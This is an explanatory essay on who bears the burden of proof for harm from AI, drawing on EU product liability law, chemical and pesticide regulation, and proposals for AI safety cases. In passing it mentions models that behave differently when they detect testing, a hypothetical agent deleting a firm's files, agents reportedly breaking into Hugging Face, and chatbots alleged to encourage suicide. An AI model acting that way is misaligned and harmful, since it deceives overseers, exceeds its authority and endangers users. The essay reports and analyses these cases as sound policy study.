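The same presumption applies if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use of the product. The directive's preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, which is close to what happened to Gladys Escola. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

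The presumption for excessive difficulty will probably matter most for AI. It applies when the claimant, even after disclosure, would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant must also show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology and states that claimants do not have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

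This presumption helps claimants more in countries with a higher ordinary standard of proof. In Ireland, civil claimants only have to show that a fact is more likely than not, so someone who has shown that a defect is "likely" has arguably proved it already. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, with no serious doubt left, even in civil cases, so a claimant who could only show that a defect is likely would usually lose without the presumption.

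### What the manufacturer can answer

A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The European Union's directive does not specify how much evidence this takes, which leaves the question to national law. In Germany, a party rebutting a statutory presumption generally has to prove the opposite, so the burden of persuasion moves to the manufacturer. The US malfunction doctrine usually permits but does not require the jury to infer a defect.

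The manufacturer also has defenses, which it must prove. It is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defense does not apply to defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, or to a lack of updates needed for safety, so a developer that can still update its model can rarely use it. The manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is objective, so a developer cannot meet it by showing only that it did not look for the defect.

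Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, or to data used for work. An investor who loses money by following a chatbot's advice therefore has no claim under it, and neither does a job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm. A company that loses its customer records to a faulty AI agent would also have to rely on a contract or on other national law.

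### A wrong insulin dose

Suppose that in October 2028 a German company starts selling an app that uses an AI model to recommend insulin doses. A woman with diabetes normally takes about 7 units after dinner. One evening the app recommends 14. She takes them, her blood sugar falls dangerously low, and she faints and breaks her hip.

A woman who sues over an insulin-dosing app after fainting starts with the whole burden of proof. Her medical records prove the injury, and a doctor can testify that too much insulin made her faint. But she loses without further evidence that the app was defective, because she may have entered the meal incorrectly or her glucose sensor may have sent a false reading.

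Her records and her doctor's opinion probably make the claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose the app's log for that evening, the model's test results and any reports of similar overdoses. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It would probably also presume causation, because a defect that causes overdoses typically results in low blood sugar. However, the directive does not say whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. The company would then have to prove that the app was safe or that something else caused the injury.

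If the company discloses everything, an obvious malfunction would also shift the burden. If the app had recommended 140 units, she would not have to explain why it did. But it recommended 14, which can be the right dose after a large meal, so this presumption does not help her.

A breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, might lead a court to presume a defect. The Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk and requires suitable training data and an appropriate level of accuracy. Suppose the company's files show that it trained the model almost entirely on people who rarely exercise and did not check whether it worked for anyone else, while the woman runs every day. If the court finds that the company broke the Act's rules on data, it must presume a defect, because those rules are partly meant to prevent this kind of error. Registering the app late would not have this effect.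 The Act separately presumes that models trained with very large amounts of computing power have high-impact capabilities, but that presumption only determines their developers' duties, not whether a product is defective.

If the app had gone on sale in 2027, she would have had to look for a breach of the EU's older rules on medical devices, because EU lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the member states had already agreed on that date when talks stalled over other points in April 2026, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026).

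Now suppose she finds no breach. Her expert testifies that the model tends to recommend too much insulin after exercise, but cannot trace the 14 units to that tendency, because nobody can fully explain how the model arrives at a dose. The company's expert replies that the tendency is too small to matter. The court could find that proof is excessively difficult and that both a defect and a causal link are likely. It would then presume both, and the company would lose if the evidence stayed balanced.

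The log gives the company its best chance of rebutting these presumptions. If it shows that she entered 140 grams of carbohydrate instead of 70, and that 14 units was the right dose for 140 grams, the company can argue that the model worked. She can reply that people often mistype numbers and that a safe app would have asked her to confirm such a large meal. If she wins, the court may still reduce her compensation because of her own mistake. The company could instead argue that nobody could have discovered the problem in 2028, but its own test results would make this hard to prove.

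### Twenty-seven national laws

Injured people can generally use these presumptions against a company only after their country has passed a law implementing the directive (transposition). The deadline is 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished, twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October.

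At least four countries had passed laws implementing the directive by early December. The number may be higher, because the Netherlands and Slovakia were also on course to finish in the fall. Some countries will be late. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, and Sweden's bill, described in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), would take effect on 1 January 2027. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but an injured person cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

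The national laws will also differ on the burden of proof, even though the directive forbids most departures from its text. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. Finland will also deny manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, a departure the directive does permit. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile information it already has into new documents. Finland's does not, and it rules out fines for companies that ignore an order to present their evidence more clearly, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The woman with the insulin app would have a better chance in Finland than in Germany of defeating a defense that the defect was undiscoverable, but she might find it harder to get a usable explanation of the model's test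 results.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims under national law. Companies as well as individuals can bring these claims, which can cover more kinds of loss. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems even before the injured party sued. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

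The proposal would also have let a court presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's behavior. The claimant would first have had to establish the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the behavior, and prove that the behavior caused the harm. If an AI agent deleted a small firm's files after the agent's developer carelessly left out a safeguard, the firm could not use the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. Under the proposal, it would have had to prove the carelessness, but it could have avoided explaining how the missing safeguard led the agent to delete the files.

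The proposed AI liability directive had critics and competitors before the Commission gave up on it in 2025. A study for the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file recommended a regulation on all software instead. *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* (Stieffatre, 2025) reported that Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, defended it as a way to combine 27 national liability laws but was willing to drop it if it added no value.

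Members of the European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, during a debate on global AI rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said AI companies should be held liable just as a manufacturer is when its phone charger explodes. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

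On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but that national governments had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some of the same issues (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

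The Product Liability Directive will treat a consumer's AI app much like a charger, so Van Sparrentak's charger example is a poor argument for a new law. Her point about testing is stronger. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company, and a model still in testing may not have reached the market. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, says that several members of the Parliament see this gap in the protection of European businesses.

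The AI Act does not fill this gap. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, points out that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. Kokalari's worry about cost is more serious, since a new presumption would apply to European start-ups as well as to OpenAI, but a start-up that sells across Europe already faces 27 sets of rules on fault. The old proposal would also have left much of the problem unsolved, because a company like Hugging Face would still have had to establish fault. Any revival also needs the support of national governments, and Síkela gave no sign that they had changed their minds.

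### Chatbots as products in the United States

American courts first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability law covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book. The court suggested that software might be different if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

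Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

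Conway's distinction is easy to apply to age checks but much harder to apply to the model itself. Developers train a model to respond in certain ways, so a complaint that a chatbot encouraged a suicide is about both its design and its words.

Adam Raine's parents made a complaint of that kind when they sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over their 16-year-old son's suicide. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. OpenAI denies causing the death and says that Raine misused the product. Because California follows *Barker*, the parents would first have to prove that the design caused their son's death, which is often the hardest thing to prove after a suicide. OpenAI could then have to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

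Congress could settle whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and government lawyers sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

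Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, and the claimant still has to prove that it did.

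## Environmental law: proof of harm, proof of safety and missing data

A product liability claim starts with an injury. An environmental agency often has to decide before anyone can identify a victim, much like a regulator deciding whether a developer may release an AI model. Chemical laws allow an unusually direct comparison of burden-of-proof rules, because legislatures have assigned the burden differently for the same kind of risk and sometimes for the same substance.

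### Proving harm under the 1976 Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals in the United States. To restrict a chemical already in use, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. About 62,000 chemicals were in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. Rothschild (2023) explains in *Unreasonable Risk* that the Act let them stay on the market without safety testing.

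A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before making it and hand over any existing test results, but it did not have to run any tests. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety data. Testing could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. EPA instead predicted a chemical's toxicity from that of similar molecules. In one check on a group of polymers, the predictions were very accurate for rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae growth.

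Section 4 of the Act let EPA require tests of a chemical if it found that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. EPA therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would produce such evidence. It could avoid this problem by finding instead that companies made the chemical in large quantities and that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. In either case, EPA also had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

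In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), a federal appeals court set a fairly low bar for how much suspected risk EPA had to show before requiring tests on a chemical. EPA needed "more than a mere hunch", according to the case summary in ELR's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, and could infer human exposure even if some direct evidence contradicted it. But EPA still had to complete a formal rulemaking each time and defend the result in court. GAO found that by 2005 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals.

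A voluntary program that began in 1998 did better. Companies agreed to supply basic data on most of the roughly 2,800 chemicals that the US made or imported in the largest amounts, though no company volunteered to cover about 300 of them. Even with those data, EPA would have had to prove an unreasonable risk before restricting a chemical. By 1994 it had restricted four new chemicals and five existing ones, and its officials told GAO that the threshold was very high. In 2009 GAO still counted only five existing chemicals that EPA had restricted, and Congress had ordered the controls on one of them, PCBs.

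### Benzene and asbestos

The most influential American decision on the burden of proof for toxic substances concerns workplaces. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukemia at much higher levels, but OSHA had little evidence about its effect at 10 parts per million. It relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

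The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. Congress had required companies to prove a substance safe under some laws, but not under the workplace safety law. Stevens worried that OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs for little benefit, since workplaces contain thousands of suspected carcinogens. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, and OSHA had rejected this figure without offering one of its own.

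Only three of the nine justices signed the passage that set the standard of proof, though a fourth agreed that OSHA could not shift the burden to industry. The three did not require scientific certainty, and they let OSHA make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. They said a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could count as a significant risk, but a one-in-a-billion chance could not.

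OSHA then carried out a risk assessment and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989) estimated that exposures above that limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukemia deaths. The burden of proof delayed the rule but did not change the limit. The wide range of the estimate suggests that the risk was hard to quantify.

EPA lost a larger case over asbestos, which had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. After ten years of work, the agency banned almost all uses in 1989. The Fifth Circuit set the ban aside in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The 1976 Act required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and the court concluded that a ban needed more proof than a milder rule. EPA had to show that warning labels, workplace controls and the Act's other lesser measures would all fail,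 but it had compared the ban only with no further regulation. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could stop a release only by proving that filters, monitoring and restricted access were each inadequate.

EPA did not reissue the ban, and for the next 25 years it did not try to ban any other existing chemical under that part of the Act. Many of its staff and supporters blamed the duty to weigh costs against benefits. Rothschild disagrees, arguing from EPA's archives that the agency could have justified the ban even so if it had quantified more of the health benefits. If that is right, changing the legal test could not have fully solved the problem, because any test requires some estimate of the harm.

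### The 2016 amendments

Congress rewrote much of the Act in 2016. EPA can now order tests when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. EPA must decide on each new chemical before a company can make it, and must restrict the chemical if the agency has too little information. For existing chemicals, EPA must ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy.

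The new power to order tests has limits. An industry group challenged an EPA order to test whether the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane harms reproduction in birds. EPA (2023) argued that it could order the test without first showing that birds were exposed to toxic amounts. In 2024 an appeals court set the order aside because EPA had not properly supported its claim that it needed the test.

For existing chemicals, EPA still has to prove the risk. In 2024 it banned 40 of 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers, and set strict limits for the other 13. The industry's challenge was the first court test of the new kind of restriction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the whole rule. Jones (2026) reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that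 EPA had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole, but the court required it to prove an unreasonable risk for each use. The court also found no good evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Bergeson (2026) expects far-reaching effects on other chemicals in *The East Fork Decision*. EPA was already rewriting its rule on perchloroethylene, another solvent, by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025).

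The European Union restricted paint strippers containing methylene chloride in 2009, under a procedure that also required the authorities to establish the risk. Who bears the burden of proof therefore cannot by itself explain the American result. The standard of proof and how closely courts review the decision matter too.

A new American ban on several uses of asbestos survived court challenges in November 2026. Chemical companies thought the ban went too far, while health groups and a union thought it did not go far enough. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed all the challenges because no challenger had shown that the rule injured it or its members in a way that entitled it to sue. The court therefore did not decide whether EPA had proved its case.

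The wording of a law's threshold for action can make an agency's task much easier. The federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites lets EPA list a substance that "may present substantial danger". In 2026 an appeals court held that "may" requires only a possibility and upheld the listing of two long-lasting industrial chemicals (Williams Mullen, *EPA’s PFAS Hazardous Substance Designation Survives Challenge*). Listing a chemical makes polluters pay for cleaning it up but does not ban it, so a lower threshold is easier to defend.

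The 2016 bargain is under pressure. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thinks substantive changes are unlikely before the current Congress ends.

### No data, no market

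The EU took a different approach in 2007 with REACH, its main regulation on chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. This rule is known as "no data, no market." The amount of data required depends on the tonnage, so the authorities do not need evidence of danger before asking for it. Older chemicals had to meet the same requirement in stages.

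By the last deadline for older chemicals, in 2018, about 13,600 companies had filed almost 90,000 registrations for some 21,500 substances. These figures are not directly comparable with EPA's record of requiring tests for fewer than 200 chemicals, because many registrations rely on old studies, on predictions from similar substances, or on arguments that a test is unnecessary.

The data has been poor. In 2015 German government scientists reported that, of about 1,900 registrations for the chemicals sold in the largest amounts, 58% failed at least one of the requirements they examined. The EU's chemicals agency found important information missing in about two-thirds of the registrations it checked in 2017, although it had picked many of them because it suspected gaps. At first, the agency mainly checks that a registration is complete. Until 2020 it had to examine only 5% of registrations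 in depth, and the EU has since raised that share to 20%.

REACH shifts only part of the burden of proof to companies. A company bears the burden of production when it registers a substance, but it does not have to convince anyone that the substance is safe. To restrict a substance, the authorities must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The burden of persuasion shifts to the company only for substances on a special authorization list, which has 59 entries. A company may use one of these substances only if it shows that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

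### Pesticides

American pesticide law goes further. A company cannot sell a pesticide until EPA registers it, and the company must provide the evidence that the pesticide will not cause unreasonable harm. EPA can later demand more data and suspend the registration if the company doesn't supply them.

The company's burden continues after approval. Under EPA's hearing rules, whoever wants to cancel a registration must first present a case for doing so (the burden of production). The company then bears the burden of persuasion. A federal appeals court confirmed this division in 1976, rejecting an argument by the maker of the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane that EPA had to prove them unsafe.

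A 1988 law required companies to bring the evidence on older pesticides up to modern standards. EPA sorted these products into 613 groups, and 229 dropped out before the agency finished its review, mostly because companies stopped defending them. Pesticide law thus removed more products for lack of company support than the 1976 Act removed through proof of harm. Some of the abandoned pesticides may have been safe but not profitable enough to justify new studies.

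A default rule that favors safety also works only if someone applies it. In 2007 environmental groups asked EPA to end the use of the insecticide chlorpyrifos on food crops because of evidence that it harms children's brains. The law allows residues on food only if EPA is reasonably certain that they are harmless. EPA's scientists could not reach that conclusion, but the agency left chlorpyrifos in use and said the science was unresolved. In 2021 a court held that unresolved science was a reason to withdraw approval rather than delay. EPA then banned chlorpyrifos on food, but another court overturned the ban in 2023 because EPA had not properly considered keeping a few uses that might be safe.

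### Two mixed designs

Proposition 65, which California voters adopted in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to a chemical that the state has listed as known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Members of the public can sue a business that does not warn. The person suing must prove the exposure. To avoid the duty to warn about a carcinogen, the business must prove that a lifetime of exposure at that level poses no significant risk, which the state defines as at most one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people.

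This rule gives companies a reason to want a clear limit, whereas a company facing the 1976 Act could benefit from delay. California has published more than 300 safe levels that businesses can rely on. But the burden can produce odd results when evidence is thin. Roasting coffee creates small amounts of acrylamide, a listed chemical. In 2018 a judge ruled against Starbucks and other coffee sellers because they had not proved that coffee's health benefits justified a more lenient limit. The next year the state exempted coffee from the warning.

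Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 business leaders for a study published in 2025. About 78% said that Proposition 65 had led their companies to change product ingredients. The leaders volunteered and were describing their own companies, so the share may be lower among businesses in general. A 2024 study of blood and urine samples found that levels of bisphenol A, used in plastics, fell by about 15% after California listed it. Levels of bisphenol S, a close relative not yet listed, rose by about 20% over the same period. Other pressures on manufacturers probably contributed to both changes.

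Free speech law also limits the duty to warn. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators do not think it causes cancer. The state could not force companies to present one side of a scientific dispute as settled.

Germany's Environmental Liability Act, in force since 1991, applies a mixed burden of proof to compensation claims. Under section 6, a court presumes that an industrial plant caused an injury if the plant was capable of causing it in the circumstances. To decide whether it was, the court looks at the plant's processes, the substances it released, the weather, the timing and the type of injury. For example, if a factory releases an acid and the leaves in a vineyard downwind turn brown the next day, the grower does not have to trace the acid from the chimney to the vines.

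The presumption does not apply if the operator shows that it ran the plant properly, meaning it met its special safety duties and had no breakdown. The grower can demand information from the operator, but if the plant was following its permit, the grower must prove causation in the ordinary way. The operator can also defeat the presumption by pointing to another cause capable of producing the same injury, such as a frost. These exceptions are broad, and published judgments applying the presumption are rare. An AI law copied from section 6 would reward developers for following safety rules, but it would help few victims if those rules were weak or out of date.

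### One solvent under different laws

Suppose everyone agrees that a solvent causes cancer at high doses, but the evidence is evenly balanced on whether it does so at the doses people normally encounter.

| Law | Who must persuade | What happens to the solvent |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace law after the benzene case | Agency | The old exposure limit stays |
| US chemicals law, solvent already in use | Agency | It stays on sale |
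| US chemicals law since 2016, new solvent | In effect, the company | The agency must restrict it |
| REACH, ordinary restriction | Authorities | It stays on sale once registered |
| REACH, authorization list | Company | Its use ends unless the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists |
| US pesticide law | Company | It cannot get or keep a registration |
| Proposition 65, once listed | Business | It stays on sale with a warning |

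### Does precaution reverse the burden?

Supporters of the stricter regimes often appeal to the precautionary principle. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This allows a government to act on incomplete evidence but does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. Stronger versions, such as the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, place the burden on whoever proposes a risky activity.

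International judges have disagreed about which version is law. In 1995 France planned to resume underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen an earlier case about French tests in the atmosphere. The court refused by twelve votes to three. Judge Weeramantry, who dissented, pointed out that a country complaining of an environmental threat may be unable to prove it because the other country holds most of the information. He thought New Zealand had made out a prima facie case and that France should have to answer it.

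The court addressed the burden of proof directly in *Pulp Mills* (2010). Uruguay had authorized a large pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina argued that Uruguay had to prove the mill would not cause significant damage. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might help interpret the river treaty but denied that it "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof." Argentina had to prove pollution and failed, though the court did find that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina in advance. The court also said that Uruguay should cooperate in providing evidence, and that countries must assess the environmental impact of projects that may seriously harm a neighbor. These duties meet part of Weeramantry's concern by shifting some of the burden of production to the country responsible for the project.

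Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate AI. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate would not settle who must prove an AI system safe or unsafe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation creates risks too. Keeping a drug off the market may let patients die, and rejecting nuclear power may mean burning more coal. If each side must prove its choice harmless, neither can act. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, such as those from new technology, and overlook others.

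Noah Sachs replied in 2011 that the strong precautionary principle sets a default rather than banning everything with an unknown risk. A company can overcome that default with evidence, as drug and pesticide makers regularly do. This answers the objection that the principle leads to paralysis, because the law can place the burden on one side only. But it does not show that the burden belongs on the company, and the deaths of patients waiting for a drug still count against putting it there. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006, under which society should focus on avoiding the worst outcome if it has no reliable probabilities, if that outcome is unacceptable, and if it has relatively little to gain by taking the risk. Sunstein himself accepts a limited precautionary principle for catastrophes.

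The last of Gardiner's conditions is the hardest to meet for AI, because many people expect large benefits from new models.

Evidence from past scares gives Sunstein only limited support. Hansen and Tickner (2013) examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and concluded that only four were cases of unnecessary regulation. They classified many of the others as real risks or as unresolved. The study does not measure how often precaution delays something useful, because people rarely record the benefits of a product that never reached the market.

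### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The trap in section 4 is the clearest lesson for AI. If a regulator needs evidence of a dangerous capability before it can order a dangerous-capability evaluation, it will seldom order one. REACH avoids this problem by basing its data requirements on tonnage. An AI law could base them on a model's training compute or number of users, which a regulator could apply without first proving danger.

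A duty to supply data also requires people who can check the data. European companies submitted thousands of deficient registrations even though laboratories have used standard toxicity tests for decades. AI evaluations are newer and less standardized, so a regulator that only checked whether a developer had submitted a report would probably learn less from it. But there are far fewer frontier models than chemicals, so an agency that could never examine 21,500 substances closely might manage to examine a few dozen models.

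The comparison between chemicals and AI models is weakest after testing. A solvent that passed a toxicity test in 2010 is the same molecule today, but a developer can update an AI model or connect it to new tools, and users can find prompts that bring out abilities the testers missed. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone with the right skills can retrain it and remove its safeguards. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that does not arise with chemicals.

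Chemical law faces a milder form of this problem, because a chemical's use can change even though its molecule does not. Under the 1976 Act, a company could produce far more of a new chemical than it had told EPA to expect, or sell it for other purposes. EPA could require a new notice by declaring a "significant new use" in advance, but GAO found that it did so for only a small share of new chemicals. A similar rule could require an AI developer to submit new evidence before, for example, letting a model run laboratory equipment. The continuing burden in pesticide law suits a changing product better than a single registration does, provided that the regulator can still withdraw the product. A regulator can order a developer to shut down a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it cannot recall every copy of published weights.

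Dose limits are also harder to apply to AI. An agency can often make a chemical acceptably safe by reducing exposure, and it can correct the limit if workers start to fall ill. But if an AI system can help with a biological attack, a single successful user may be enough to cause severe harm.

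## The view that developers must prove safety before release

An American pesticide maker must persuade a regulator that its product is safe enough before selling it, and it keeps that burden while the product is on sale. Some AI researchers and lawyers want a similar rule for frontier models. The developer would bear the burdens of production and persuasion, and could not release a model until it had shown that the model was safe enough.

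### Why put the burden on the developer?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive." In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) turned that demand into a proposal for regulators. The regulator would list the risks and set the highest acceptable probability for each, and the developer would have to show that its system stayed below every limit. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These limits are hard to interpret because their table gives no time period. For example, a daily risk of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 1 in 270 over a year.

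The approach of requiring developers to prove safety before release comes from industries where "the burden of proof is on the developer or manufacturer." For example, the designer of an American nuclear reactor must show that serious damage to the core would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

Much of the evidence that supporters of this view want could come only from the developer, because it concerns how the company trained the model and what happens inside it. A right to see the developer's documents would not be enough, because the regulator would see only the results of tests that the developer had chosen to run.

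The harm may also be irreversible. A court can make a company pay for a broken hip, but no payment could make up for an epidemic that killed millions of people.

Supporters add that a record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, and managers took this as a sign that the damage was tolerable. Feynman answered that the fact that a danger had not yet caused a catastrophe was "no guarantee that it will not the next time" unless engineers completely understood it. On this view, a developer's inability to explain why its model behaves well is itself a risk, even if the model passed every test.

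Wasil and colleagues therefore want more than test scores. One of their proposed checks would give a developer a group of models that produce the same outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Some would follow instructions only when they inferred that someone was watching, and the developer would have to identify them by examining the models' internal workings. The proposal was ambitious for 2024, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

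The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed a similar rule to address more ordinary harms, such as discrimination and manipulation. In a 2024 article on licensing high-risk AI, they argued that lawsuits and fines come too late for people who have already lost a job or a benefit. A company would need a license before using a high-risk system, which it would get only by showing that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The appropriateness requirement goes beyond safety. A company might prove that its software reads job applicants' emotions accurately and still fail to justify using it to hire people.

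Supporters also appeal to international law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden base a state's duty to regulate AI partly on the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. Some international texts go further and assign the burden of proof. Under the non-binding World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, anyone proposing a risky activity should show that its benefits outweigh the damage. The 1996 London Protocol, which binds the countries that have joined it, prohibits dumping waste at sea except for a short list of materials, which still require a permit. Governments could write a similar treaty for AI. Without one, the International Court of Justice's refusal to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills* makes it hard to argue that developers already bear it.

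### How a safety case works

A duty to prove safety needs an agreed form of proof, and most supporters of the rule propose a safety case. Engineers developed the method after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly followed fixed design rules, which critics thought gave them too little reason to examine their systems as a whole (Buhl, Sett et al., *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases. An operator cannot run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case, so the operator bears the burden of persuasion.

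A safety case has four parts: an objective for how safe the system must be, an argument that the system meets the objective, evidence for the argument, and a scope, which is the set of conditions under which all of this holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is a chance of less than 1 in 10 million per year that the chatbot causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to do this, and supports the argument with its own evaluations, reports from outside testers, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model with better prompts and software. The scope includes a margin for a year of such improvements, and the developer must write a new case once they exceed it.

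The reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer therefore has to show both that its model scored below the danger threshold in the company's own policy and that a model below that threshold is safe enough. The second is often harder to show.

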